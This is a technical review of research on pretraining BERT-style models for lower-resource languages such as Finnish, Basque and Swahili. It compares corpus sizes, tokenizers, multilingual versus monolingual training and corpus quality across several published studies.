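Later work supports a role for both factors but suggests that fertility is a rough guide. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, studied the performance gap between languages such as English and those that build long words out of many parts, such as Turkish. The gap shrank most when they equalised the amount of training text, adjusting for the extra bytes some languages need to express the same content. They found some evidence that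 tokenizer quality mattered, but none that splitting words at meaningful boundaries helped. FinBERT's neat division of *valtiovarainministeri* may therefore be less useful than it looks.

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, tested tokenizers on a much larger scale, training models with 54 tokenizers on the same mix of 31 languages and measuring how well each model predicted text. The choice of tokenizer made more difference in languages with less training text. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data made predictions worse in every language. But giving the smaller languages a larger share of that data also made predictions in those languages worse, especially when the models went over the same text repeatedly. The tokenizer measurements associated with good predictions varied by language.

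### The curse of multilinguality

The first step from mBERT to FinBERT is to give one language the model's whole capacity. In a model of fixed size, each added language leaves fewer parameters for the others. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) called the resulting loss of accuracy the "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They tested models on classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

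Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in languages with little text, because a model can apply what it learns from one language to another. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

Widening the network made a 30-language model as accurate as the 7-language one, but a 100-language model still fell short. The researchers attributed this to the vocabulary, which they had kept at 150,000 entries. In another test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the network to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so part of the curse of multilinguality is due to a shortage of vocabulary.

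Sharing a model across languages also has an advantage when labelled data exist in several of them. Conneau and colleagues compared seven monolingual models with one model for all seven languages. When they fine-tuned the shared model on the labelled examples in all seven languages together, it reached 80.0%, while the monolingual models averaged 77.5%. Most of the labelled examples were machine translations from English.

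### Three tests that include Finnish

Sharing parameters between languages does not always do harm. Of the 42 single-language Wikipedia models that Pyysalo and colleagues released in 2020, 28 parsed better than mBERT and 14 parsed worse. Their average score was only 0.5 points higher than mBERT's (86.6 versus 86.1).

| Language | Wikipedia tokens | mBERT | Own Wikipedia model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
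| Finnish | 97 million | 87.6 | 90.8 | +3.2 |
| Estonian | 38 million | 85.9 | 87.4 | +1.6 |
| Basque | 45 million | 83.0 | 83.7 | +0.7 |
| English | 2.7 billion | 88.1 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
| Galician | 58 million | 83.1 | 82.6 | −0.4 |
| Belarusian | 34 million | 81.8 | 79.8 | −2.0 |

Belarusian lost the most. It has little text, and mBERT could draw on the closely related Russian. Galician, which is close to Portuguese and Spanish, also lost a little, while Basque, which has no known relatives, gained with less text. Finnish and Estonian are related to each other but to few of mBERT's other languages. The researchers saw signs that a separate model helps most with 100 million to a billion tokens, though they called the data very noisy.

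A BERT-sized model seems able to handle two languages with little loss of accuracy. In *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling*, Chang, Pyysalo and colleagues (2020) combined FinBERT's corpus with 3.8 billion tokens of English. They kept the network the same size but gave it a vocabulary of 80,000 entries, equal to those of FinBERT and the English BERT combined. The table shows accuracy on the Yle and Ylilauta topic tasks with 100,000 training examples. All three models distinguish capital from lowercase letters.

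| Model | Languages | News | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 1 | 91.7 | 82.5 |
| Bilingual BERT | 2 | 91.4 | 81.4 |
| mBERT | 104 | 90.3 | 76.5 |

The bilingual model closed about three-quarters of the gap between mBERT and FinBERT on news and four-fifths on forum posts. It was trained on about half as many Finnish examples as FinBERT, since both models had the same total number of training examples. The forum result also fits the domain explanation, because the bilingual model was trained on the Suomi24 posts too. On eight English tasks, it matched the average score of Google's English BERT.

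In *FinEst BERT and CroSloEngual BERT*, Ulčar and Robnik-Šikonja (2020) trained FinEst BERT on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 63% were English, 25% Finnish and 13% Estonian, with a vocabulary of about 75,000 entries. Its F1 in recognising Finnish names was 95.9%, compared with 92.2% for mBERT, but it also had roughly nine times as much Finnish text. The researchers did not compare it with a monolingual model, and they used fewer types of name than the FinBERT team, so we cannot tell from the scores how much training on the other two languages lowered performance on Finnish.

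For languages with few labels, the more useful result is that a model for a few chosen languages can make labels from another language usable. When fine-tuned on English names only and tested on Finnish, FinEst BERT scored 90.1% and mBERT 77.0%. With Estonian training data, they scored 91.2% and 83.9%.

### What an added language costs

These models from 2019 and 2020 differ in too many ways to give a general price for adding a language. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated one from a study of 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Unlike BERT, these models predict the following word, and the study measured loss, not classification accuracy. The researchers fitted this formula to the runs that varied the number of languages:

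*L* = *L*∞ + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*L* is the loss in one language, *K* the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens in that language. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited text.

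The estimate for φ was 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages makes the capacity term about 16% larger if the model stays the same size. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, which makes the text term about 5% smaller, because the model applies what it learns from one language to others. To cover four times as many languages without losing quality, developers need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language.

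By the same formula, a model for 100 languages would need about three times as many parameters as a monolingual one. This extrapolates beyond the 50 languages in these runs and is only a rough indication for BERT models. However, mBERT's network has the same number of layers and the same width as FinBERT's, so its layers have no extra parameters for the additional languages.

*ATLAS* describes a mild curse of multilinguality, and *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found an even milder one. Adding languages, up to 400 in all, did not necessarily harm those already in the mix, provided that their token counts stayed the same. But developers with a fixed training budget often have to reduce those counts to make room for new languages.

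The choice of companion language also matters. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages on how much training on one helped or hindered the other, with zero meaning no effect. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so on average a companion language hindered learning. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian were among the exceptions.

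A poor vocabulary could have distorted these scores, because the *ATLAS* tokenizer spread 64,000 entries over more than 400 languages. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) checked this by training models with tokenizers for 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. With the more focused tokenizers, the models represented a sentence and its translation more similarly in their early layers. But the average benefit or harm from the second language stayed within half a percentage point whichever tokenizer they used. English text helped French, made little difference to German and hindered Arabic and Chinese.

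*ATLAS* also compared pretraining from scratch with continued pretraining of a multilingual model on one language. For models with two billion parameters, starting from scratch became better only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Smaller models reach that point sooner, but a two-billion-parameter model would have to go through FinBERT's corpus at least 30 times to get there, and the Basque and Maltese corpora are about a tenth the size of FinBERT's.

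## Thirty-six small models: what 5, 25 and 125 million words buy

Many languages have far less text than Finnish, and developers working on them have to decide whether pretraining a model is worthwhile. To find out, Urbizu and colleagues (2023) pretrained 36 BERT models, using three model sizes and three corpus sizes in each of four languages, Basque, Spanish, Swahili and Finnish. The largest Finnish model made 15% fewer errors in sorting news by topic and 42% fewer in judging sentiment when it was pretrained on 125 million words instead of 5 million.

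### Three models and three corpora per language

The corpora had 5, 25 and 125 million words. The team drew the Finnish and Swahili documents at random from a collection of web pages. The Basque and Spanish corpora were three-quarters newspaper text and one-quarter Wikipedia. Finnish and Spanish have much more text than this, so the shortage there was artificial, which let the researchers change the amount of text without changing its source.

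| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million parameters | 4 | 256 | 3 million |
| 51 million parameters | 8 | 512 | 25 million |
| 124 million parameters | 12 | 768 | 86 million |

All the vocabularies had 50,000 entries, so the embeddings account for most of the smallest model's parameters. Because the team built a new vocabulary from each corpus, a larger corpus gave both the tokenizer and the model more training text, and the scores reflect both advantages.

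Every model trained on the same number of tokens, about 65 billion, over 500,000 steps of 256 passages with 512 tokens each. By the researchers' count, this meant about 500 passes over the largest corpus and 12,500 over the smallest.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on each of four tasks and averaged the scores. The tasks were finding names, sorting texts by topic, judging sentiment, and deciding whether a passage answers a question. The Finnish topic task used the 10,000 labelled Yle articles.

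### Text matters less for topics than for names

These are the largest model's Finnish scores (F1, in per cent). The last column shows how much of the shortfall from a perfect score disappeared as the corpus grew from 5 to 125 million words.

| Task | 5 million | 25 million | 125 million | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 88.4 | 89.7 | 90.1 | 15% |
| Sentiment | 90.3 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 42% |
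| Names | 80.6 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 43% |

Most of the small gain on topics came from the first fivefold increase, from 5 to 25 million words. The second added 0.4 points, which might disappear with another sample of 10,000 test articles. On sentiment, the first increase added 1.2 points and the second added 2.8. The sentiment test has only about 1,000 items, so the 1.2-point gain could be chance.

Topic classification may also have less room for improvement than its scores suggest. Even with 100,000 labelled articles, FinBERT misclassified 8% of the articles in the Yle test in 2019. Some of those articles probably fit two topics equally well, and more pretraining text would not fix such errors.

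The same calculation for all four languages shows which of the Finnish results are typical:

| Language | Topic | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 15% | 42% | 43% |
| Basque | 15% | 5% | 43% |
| Spanish | 20% | 11% | 30% |
| Swahili | 14% | 31% | 29% |

The gains on topic classification are similar across languages, although the tasks range from 4 to 12 categories and the scores from 72% to 96%. Name recognition gained more than topic classification in every language. Sentiment gains varied so much that the Finnish figure is a poor guide to other languages. One likely reason is that the Finnish dataset has only positive and negative texts, while the others include neutral ones. The corpora may also matter, since the Finnish and Swahili models gained most on sentiment and were trained on web pages, which presumably contain more opinion than newspapers and Wikipedia.

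The results do not match the distinction Urbizu and colleagues made between names and topics, which they described as shallow tasks, and sentiment, which they said needs deeper understanding. Each name is rare, so a model probably needs a lot of training text to cover enough of them, whereas a few common words such as "match" or "parliament" often indicate a topic.

### Why the question-answering scores are hard to read

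On the fourth task, the largest Finnish model scored 54.1% with 5 million words, 59.9% with 25 million and 58.6% with 125 million. The task has only two possible answers, so these scores are not far above guessing. The standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.5 points, and the test set of about 1,000 items adds a margin of error of three points. FinBERT, which was pretrained on far more text, scored 57.2%, below the models trained on 25 million and 125 million words.

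Basque had only 238 test items, so its scores have a margin of error of more than five points. The nine Swahili models all scored between 62% and 64%, and their ranking followed no clear pattern.

Spanish is the exception. Its largest model improved steadily from 67.4% to 81.1%, removing 42% of its errors. Spanish had 30,000 training examples and 4,000 test items, while the other languages had 2,000 to 7,000 training examples. More text can evidently help a lot with this task, but the other three datasets were too small to show it.

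### Close to FinBERT on a fraction of the text

The largest Finnish model, pretrained on 125 million words, classified 90.1% of the Yle test articles correctly. FinBERT, pretrained on roughly 25 times as much text (3.3 billion tokens), reached 90.6% with the same number of labelled articles, a gain of less than half a point.

Both models have twelve layers and a vocabulary of 50,000, and both were tested on the same articles, but FinBERT's corpus was more varied and probably contained many of those articles. According to the settings that Virtanen and colleagues published, FinBERT processed up to 137 billion tokens in pretraining, about twice as many as the smaller project's models. Its developers searched for the best fine-tuning settings, while Urbizu and colleagues used a single learning rate and tuned only the number of passes over the labelled data, up to ten.

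Most of these differences should favour FinBERT, so the half-point gap is more likely to overstate than understate how much the extra text helped on this task.

FinBERT's lead is larger on other tasks. It scored 95.6% on Finnish sentiment, against 94.4%, making about a fifth fewer errors. The published scores for recognizing names are 92.4% and 89.0%, but the two teams seem to have set up the task differently, since mBERT scored 90.3% in the FinBERT study and 88.9% in the later one.

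### Five million words against mBERT

The researchers compared their models with mBERT in Basque and Swahili. mBERT was trained on only about 35 million words of Basque and 11 million of Swahili. The scores are for the largest model.

| Task | 5 million | 25 million | 125 million | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque topic | 71.7 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 70.6 |
| Basque sentiment | 67.2 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 67.3 |
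| Basque names | 73.1 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 79.4 |
| Swahili topic | 92.0 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| Swahili sentiment | 69.6 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 69.2 |
| Swahili names | 88.9 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 |

The 125-million-word models beat mBERT in all six comparisons, but they were also trained on several times as much text in the language. The 5-million-word models had less text than mBERT had in either language, yet they did at least as well on topics and about as well on sentiment, though clearly worse on names. Many names are the same or nearly the same in other languages, so mBERT could have learned them from any of its 104 Wikipedias.

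Finnish shows the same pattern, although mBERT was trained on far more Finnish than Basque text. mBERT scored 88.2% on topics and 88.1% on sentiment, both slightly below the Finnish model trained on 5 million words. On names, it scored eight points above the 5-million-word model and level with the 125-million-word model.

mBERT also did best of all on the Basque question-answering task, with 78.5%, but the test set there is the one with 238 items.

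The study also tested a cheaper alternative, an older type of recurrent network called Flair, pretrained on the 125-million-word corpora. In Finnish, even the smallest BERT pretrained on the smallest corpus classified topics better than Flair, by 88.2% to 86.6%. On names, however, Flair scored 84.8%, higher than any BERT pretrained on 5 million words. A developer with very little text therefore has less reason to build a small BERT for extracting names than for sorting documents.

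### When a larger model is worth training

With 5 million words, model size made almost no difference to Finnish topic classification. The three models scored between 88.2% and 88.5%. With 125 million words, they scored 89.2%, 89.6% and 90.1%.

The smallest model improved little when its corpus grew from 25 million to 125 million words. Its score on Finnish names rose from 76.8% with 5 million words to 81.5% with 25 million, but only to 81.8% with 125 million. Its accuracy at filling in hidden words also levelled off at 25 million words, at about 37%, while the largest model's rose from 41.8% to 49.9%.

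Pretraining the largest model took 76 hours on the team's cloud processors, and the smallest took 10. The researchers recommended the middle model for a corpus of about 25 million words because it did nearly as well as the largest with less than half the computation. They also stopped training the largest model early, at 200,000 steps, which took about a third more computation than training the middle model for 500,000. The largest model still scored higher than the middle model on all four Spanish tasks and three of the four Swahili tasks, and the two tied in Finnish.

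(Models can be much smaller than any of these and still benefit. Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, found that pretraining helped networks with as few as 1.25 million parameters, on English text with a restricted vocabulary.)

### Overfitting that did little harm

A model trained on the same 5 million words thousands of times starts to memorise them, which is called overfitting. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. The researchers saved their models at intervals, so they could check whether overfitting damaged the classifiers. The table compares two versions of the medium-sized Finnish model trained on the smallest corpus.

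| Measure | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | 6.56 | 8.90 |
| Hidden words guessed correctly | 29.5% | 28.2% |
| Topic | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 89.6 |
| Names | 80.2 | 79.7 |

The rise in loss from 6.56 to 8.90 means that the model assigned the correct word about a tenth of its earlier probability, in geometric mean. But its top prediction was right nearly as often as before. The model had apparently become much more confident when it was wrong, which raises the loss sharply but need not affect what a classifier can learn from the encoder.

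The other languages gave similar results, with small gains and losses. The researchers checked this only for the two smaller models, and only with the smallest corpus. They concluded that overfitting in pretraining did not carry over to the tasks, and they used the final versions throughout. The extra steps were harmless but mostly wasted. For a corpus of 5 million words, the researchers recommended training the largest model for about 20,000 steps.

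Deshpande and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' success at predicting hidden words and their scores on English tasks. The Finnish figures show a limit to using hidden-word loss to predict task scores. It may work well for comparing models that differ in size or training text, but poorly when the same model is trained repeatedly on the same text.

### The disagreement with earlier scaling laws

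A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how performance depends on parameters, text and computation. Two well-known ones, by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, give the best way to spend a fixed amount of computation *C*. The best number of parameters *N* and of training tokens *D* grow as

*N* ∝ *C*^*a*, *D* ∝ *C*^*b*.

Kaplan's team estimated *a* at 0.73 and *b* at 0.27, so a model trained with ten times the computation should have 5.4 times the parameters and be trained on 1.9 times the text. Hoffmann's team estimated both at 0.5, so parameters and text should each increase by a factor of 3.2.

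The recommended corpus size for the study's three model sizes is about 3, 25 and 86 million tokens under Hoffmann's law, and less than a million under Kaplan's, even for the largest model. Urbizu and colleagues concluded that the smallest model needs at least 25 million words and the other two need at least 125 million.

The gap is real, but the two sides concern partly different problems. Hoffmann's law describes how to divide a computing budget, assuming that text is plentiful and the model trains on it only once. It does not imply that a model stops improving beyond the recommended amount of text. Someone working on Basque, by contrast, has a fixed supply of text and some freedom to train on it repeatedly. The earlier laws also describe models that predict every following word, while BERT predicts only 15% of the tokens at each pass and so probably needs more passes to learn the same amount.

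### Millions of words for grammar, billions for common sense

The estimate that models need 10 to 100 million words to learn syntax and semantics comes from English experiments by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*. They tested twelve models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books, along with RoBERTa, a BERT-style model pretrained on about 30 billion words.

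To see what the models had learned about grammar, the researchers trained small classifiers on the frozen models to identify word classes, sentence structure and similar features. About 90% of the possible improvement in syntax came within the first 10 million words. Performance on semantic features took longer to improve and was still rising slightly after 100 million. In a separate test, the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair. Models trained on 100 million words came within nine points of human accuracy, and increasing the text to 30 billion words closed only six of those points.

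The curve was very different for fine-tuning on five harder tasks, including answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the more plausible cause of an event. Scores rose fastest after a billion words and were generally still rising at 30 billion. Scores on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, designed to require common sense, improved noticeably only between 1 and 30 billion words.

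Zhang and colleagues suggested that the harder tasks need common-sense knowledge, which is rarely spelled out in text. Alternatively, the smaller models may have learned the grammar without learning to rely on it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supports the second explanation. It found that when either a grammatical feature or a superficial one could explain the labels, models began to favour the grammatical one only after 1 to 30 billion words of pretraining. It also suggested that pretraining on less text would probably help little in most applications. The 2023 results contradict this at least for topic classification, where pretraining on 5 million words was enough to beat the older network.

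The harder tasks may not need billions of *different* words. Zhang's team cited a contrary result by Raffel and colleagues, whose models did about as well with 500 million words as with 34 billion. Raffel's models all trained for the same number of steps regardless of corpus size, whereas the twelve in Zhang's study stopped early. Repeating the same text may therefore make up for some missing text, which would also help explain why the Finnish model came so close to FinBERT and why French models did well in 2020 with only 4 GB of text.

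### What happens at one million words

Urbizu and colleagues also tried corpora of 1 million words in preliminary runs. Scores fell so sharply that they made 5 million words their minimum, and they did not publish the scores from those runs.

In *BabyBabelLM*, Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025) collected conversations, school materials, subtitles and other text of the kind children hear and read in 45 languages. They sized each corpus to hold as much content as 1 million, 10 million or 100 million words of English. They then pretrained a model with 17 million parameters for each language and fine-tuned it to sort sentences into seven topics.

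The models averaged 73% for the nine languages with the most text, 62% for the middle fifteen and 43% for twenty of the smallest. (The remaining language had a different test.) Random guessing would score 14%.

Scores varied widely between languages. Basque scored 72.6% with 10 million words, the same as Dutch with 100 million. Estonian, the closest relative of Finnish in the collection, scored 55.2% with 10 million. The scores are spaced half a point apart, which implies only about 200 test sentences and a margin of error of around six points. The averages are more reliable, although each covers a different group of languages.

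Ten times as much text made far more difference here than 25 times as much did for Finnish news. A likely reason is the smaller number of labels. The test set of 200 sentences and the researchers' 80/20 split imply about 800 training sentences, compared with 10,000 Yle articles. Sentences also contain fewer clues than articles, and these models were trained for only ten passes over their text. The small effect of corpus size on the Yle task may therefore not hold for a developer with only a few hundred labelled texts.

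### Better methods for small corpora

*BabyBabelLM* grew out of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest with tracks for models pretrained on at most 100 million or 10 million words, about as much language as a child encounters. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that changes to the network or the training task helped most, and that the amount of computation had no strong relationship with the score in either track. The organisers had limited training to about ten passes over the text because more passes had raised scores in the previous year's contest.

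Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, won the prize for language tasks with 10 million words of training text. Their program chooses which words to hide during training by how hard they are for the model to predict, whereas BERT's hides words at random. The model averaged 58.3%, compared with 55.4% for an ordinary GPT-2 (a network that predicts the next word) trained on ten times as much text. The best reference model, which is trained to predict both hidden words and the next word, scored 57.3% with 10 million words and 63.0% with 100 million, but the 100-million-word version was also about four times as large.

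Two 2026 studies worked on the tokenizer instead. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* let models learn how to split words during pretraining. With 100 million words of English, this raised an encoder's average score on six tests from 49.4% to 53.7%, but a GPT-2 model gained only 0.2 points. The tests used no fine-tuning, so the benefit to a classifier is unknown.

Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026), in *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, kept an ordinary tokenizer but made it split words slightly differently each time. In Finnish, *pääministeri* might stay whole on one pass and become *pää* and *ministeri* on the next. They pretrained BERT models on 100 MB or 1 GB of text, roughly 22 or 220 million tokens, in languages including Swahili. Varying the splits in both pretraining and fine-tuning usually worked best, and it helped most when either raw text or labels were scarce.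 Varying them only in fine-tuning could make a model worse when there were few labels. The method gets more out of repeated passes with little extra effort, because the tokens are no longer exactly the same every time.

Most BabyLM research has used English, where researchers keep corpora small by choice. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which all have plenty of text.

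The remaining option is to use text from another language. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024), in *M³ Scaling Law*, compared ways to train models that predict the next word, with a fixed amount of computation and a limited corpus in the target language. When the corpus was large enough, training on that language alone was best. Below a threshold that depended on the amount of computation, training in two stages with more than one language was better. Mixing the languages in a single stage was never best in their experiments.

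## The same amount of text from different sources: French, Basque and eleven web languages

The Finnish models pretrained on 5 to 125 million words differed in the amount of text but not its source. *CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019) compared French models pretrained on Wikipedia with models pretrained on the same amount of web text. The web models made about a sixth fewer errors in judging whether one sentence follows from another, and using 34 times as much web text brought no further gain on that task.

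### Wikipedia against web pages in French

French has plenty of text, so the researchers simulated a shortage by limiting each corpus to 4 GB. They used the whole French Wikipedia, which is that size, and random documents from two much larger web collections, OSCAR and CCNet. OSCAR consists of French pages from Common Crawl, with little filtering beyond language identification. CCNet comes from the same archive, but its makers scored the documents with a language model trained on Wikipedia, and the researchers used only the best-scoring third. They trained one model on each 4 GB corpus and a fourth on all 138 GB of OSCAR.

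Four gigabytes is about a billion tokens, roughly twice the size of the Maltese corpus and less than a third of the Finnish one. All four models had BERT's standard size and trained for 100,000 steps, or about 400 passes over each small corpus and 12 over the full one. The scores are percentages on the development data.

| Task | Wikipedia, 4 GB | CCNet, 4 GB | OSCAR, 4 GB | OSCAR, 138 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
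| Inference between sentences | 78.3 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| Names | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Parsing: transcribed speech | 79.6 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |
| Parsing: medical texts, news, non-fiction, Wikipedia | 92.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 |
| Parsing: blogs, news, reviews, Wikipedia | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.8 |

Inference is the closest of these tasks to document classification, because the model has to put a whole text into one of three categories. The development set has 2,490 sentence pairs, so the margin of error is about 1.5 points. The three web models differ by less than that, but the Wikipedia model is more than three points behind all of them.

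The team repeated the fine-tuning four to ten times but pretrained each model only once. Martin and colleagues suggested this could explain why the small OSCAR model did slightly better on inference than the large one. It is less likely to explain the Wikipedia model's lower scores, since three separately pretrained web models all beat it by a similar amount.

### Was it the style of Wikipedia?

Martin and colleagues attributed the gap to domain, since the inference sentences come from many genres of speech and writing and Wikipedia has only one. They also pointed to the transcribed speech dataset, which has no capitals or punctuation. The small web models parsed it about 2.4 points better than the Wikipedia model did, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 points better on the other three parsing datasets.

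The speech result is weaker evidence than it looks, because speech is harder for every model to parse. The small web models made 12% fewer errors than the Wikipedia model on speech and 13 to 14% fewer on the mixture of medical texts, news, non-fiction and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia model was therefore about as far behind, in relative terms, on edited prose that included Wikipedia text.

CCNet's results are also hard to explain by style alone. Its filter favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, so the researchers expected it to fall between Wikipedia and OSCAR, but it did as well as OSCAR. Both web samples have a wider range of subjects and writers than an encyclopedia, and that variety may matter more than informality.

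### Is 4 GB enough?

The full 138 GB clearly helped with only one task, finding names, where it removed about a tenth of the errors. This fits the Finnish results, in which extra text improved name finding more than topic classification. The gain depended on fine-tuning. When the researchers froze the models and trained a separate network on their output, the models trained on the large and small OSCAR corpora scored almost the same on names (91.8% and 91.9%).

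Because the models were trained for the same number of steps, the comparison may have hidden some of the value of the larger corpus. After 400 passes over 4 GB, the loss on new text was still falling, whereas the Finnish models that made thousands of passes over 5 million words had long been overfitting. Training on the full CCNet corpus for five times as many steps raised the inference score from 82.2% to 83.0%. The French result therefore shows that 4 GB of varied text is enough for the shorter training run. Martin and colleagues thought that 1 GB might also be enough, but did not test it.

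A later French experiment used far more text and tested the effect of its quality. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) pretrained two copies of ModernBERT, a recent and faster encoder design, on a trillion tokens each. They trained one with more than three passes over 275 billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text. For the other, they removed duplicates from a larger crawl and selected good documents with a classifier, which left a trillion tokens.

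| Task | Ordinary web text | Filtered web text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| Inference between sentences | 83.3 | 83.7 |

The differences are within the variation between fine-tuning runs. The model trained on filtered text reached its final level sooner, which saves computation, but its final scores were not clearly better. Its training text also had more than three times as many different tokens, so neither the filtering nor the extra text had much effect on the final scores. Antoun and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to show a difference. That may be true of the reviews, but a model of another design trained on the ordinary web text scored 84.8% on inference, so that task still had room for improvement.

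### A hand-picked Basque crawl

Discarding text with automatic filters matters little when there are hundreds of billions of tokens to choose from, but it matters more in Basque, which has less text and where the filters make more mistakes. Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022), in *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, avoided the filters by choosing 33 Basque websites with good, openly licensed text and writing programs to extract it from each. Their corpus, EusCrawl, has 423 million tokens. News and local media supply more than four-fifths of it.

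The team compared EusCrawl with the Basque parts of CC100 and mC4, two multilingual corpora filtered automatically from Common Crawl. Native speakers rated 100 documents from each corpus without knowing which one they came from. They rated 66% of the EusCrawl documents as high quality, compared with less than 33% for each of the other two. Many documents in CC100 and mC4 had gaps, clutter or no real content, and some in mC4 were not in Basque. EusCrawl's main remaining problem was very short Wikipedia articles written to a template, such as a two-sentence article on a genus of Brazilian lizards.

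The researchers then pretrained a standard-sized model on each corpus and on the Basque Wikipedia, all for the same number of steps. The table gives average F1 scores over five fine-tuning runs.

| Corpus | Tokens | Topic | Sentiment | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 76.2 | 77.7 | 57.4 |
| CC100 | 416 million | 76.2 | 78.8 | 63.4 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | 75.3 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
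| Wikipedia | 66 million | 70.0 | 72.4 | 53.2 |

EusCrawl and CC100 make the fairest comparison because they are almost the same size. EusCrawl had at least twice the share of good documents, but the models trained on the two corpora scored the same on topic classification. The EusCrawl model did slightly worse on sentiment and six points worse on stance detection (deciding whether a writer is for or against something). The stance scores varied by 3.5 to 5 points between runs, so that gap is uncertain.

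EusCrawl differs from the other corpora in domain as well as quality. Artetxe and colleagues noted that the sentiment and stance texts are tweets, which have little in common with news, and that this could explain EusCrawl's lower scores on those tasks. If so, cleaner text might have helped a little, but not enough to make up for the poor match. The topic result is harder to explain this way, because the texts in that task are news. EusCrawl had the advantage in both quality and domain, yet it only matched the other corpora.

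The Wikipedia model did much worse than the other three, but Wikipedia is also by far the smallest corpus. A rough comparison with the Basque models from the 36-model experiment suggests that size was not the only problem. The largest of those models scored 71.7% on news topics after pretraining on 5 million words, three-quarters of them from a newspaper. The Wikipedia model scored 70.0% with several times as much text. Its results may also reflect bad luck in fine-tuning, where the team did not adjust any settings. Its scores for finding names had a standard deviation of 13 points, which suggests that at least one run failed.

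A larger network made more difference than a cleaner corpus. A model pretrained on EusCrawl did better on all five tests when it had about three times as many parameters. Its score on topic classification, for example, rose from 76.2% to 77.6%.

### Linguists' ratings in eleven languages

van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, extended the Basque design to Albanian, Bosnian, Bulgarian, Croatian, Icelandic, Macedonian, Maltese, Montenegrin, Serbian, Slovenian and Turkish. They compared CC100, mC4, OSCAR and MaCoCu, which its makers had collected by crawling national web domains directly instead of using Common Crawl.

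Two professional linguists per language rated 200 paragraphs from each available corpus on a five-point scale, from text in the wrong language or in no language to text fit for publication. The linguists agreed exactly on 48 to 87% of the paragraphs they both rated, depending on the language. About half of the disagreements were between the top two grades, which the researchers counted together as usable.

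The budget for the second half of the study covered only Albanian, Croatian, Icelandic, Serbian and Slovenian. The researchers continued pretraining XLM-R, a multilingual model that already covers these languages, for 50,000 steps on each corpus. Croatian and Serbian shared a model because they are similar. The researchers then ranked the models on four tasks, giving the same rank to models whose scores did not differ significantly.

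| Corpus | Usable paragraphs, seven languages | Average rank, five languages |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |
| All four combined | – | 1.95 |
| XLM-R without extra pretraining | – | 4.35 |

The linguists rated OSCAR's text as nearly tied for the best, but OSCAR came last of the four corpora in the ranking. CC100, which the linguists put third, came first, ahead of even the four corpora combined.

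An obvious reason for OSCAR's poor results is its size. Its Slovenian part is 0.4 GB when compressed, compared with 11 GB for mC4, so the same number of training steps meant 96 passes over OSCAR and about three over mC4. The team deliberately let the sizes differ, because strict cleaning is one of the things that makes a corpus small. They also tested the models after 10,000 steps, when a large corpus should have less of an advantage. OSCAR was then level with MaCoCu and mC4, and CC100 still led. This only partly controls for size, because 10,000 steps still meant about 19 passes over the Slovenian OSCAR and less than one over the Slovenian mC4.

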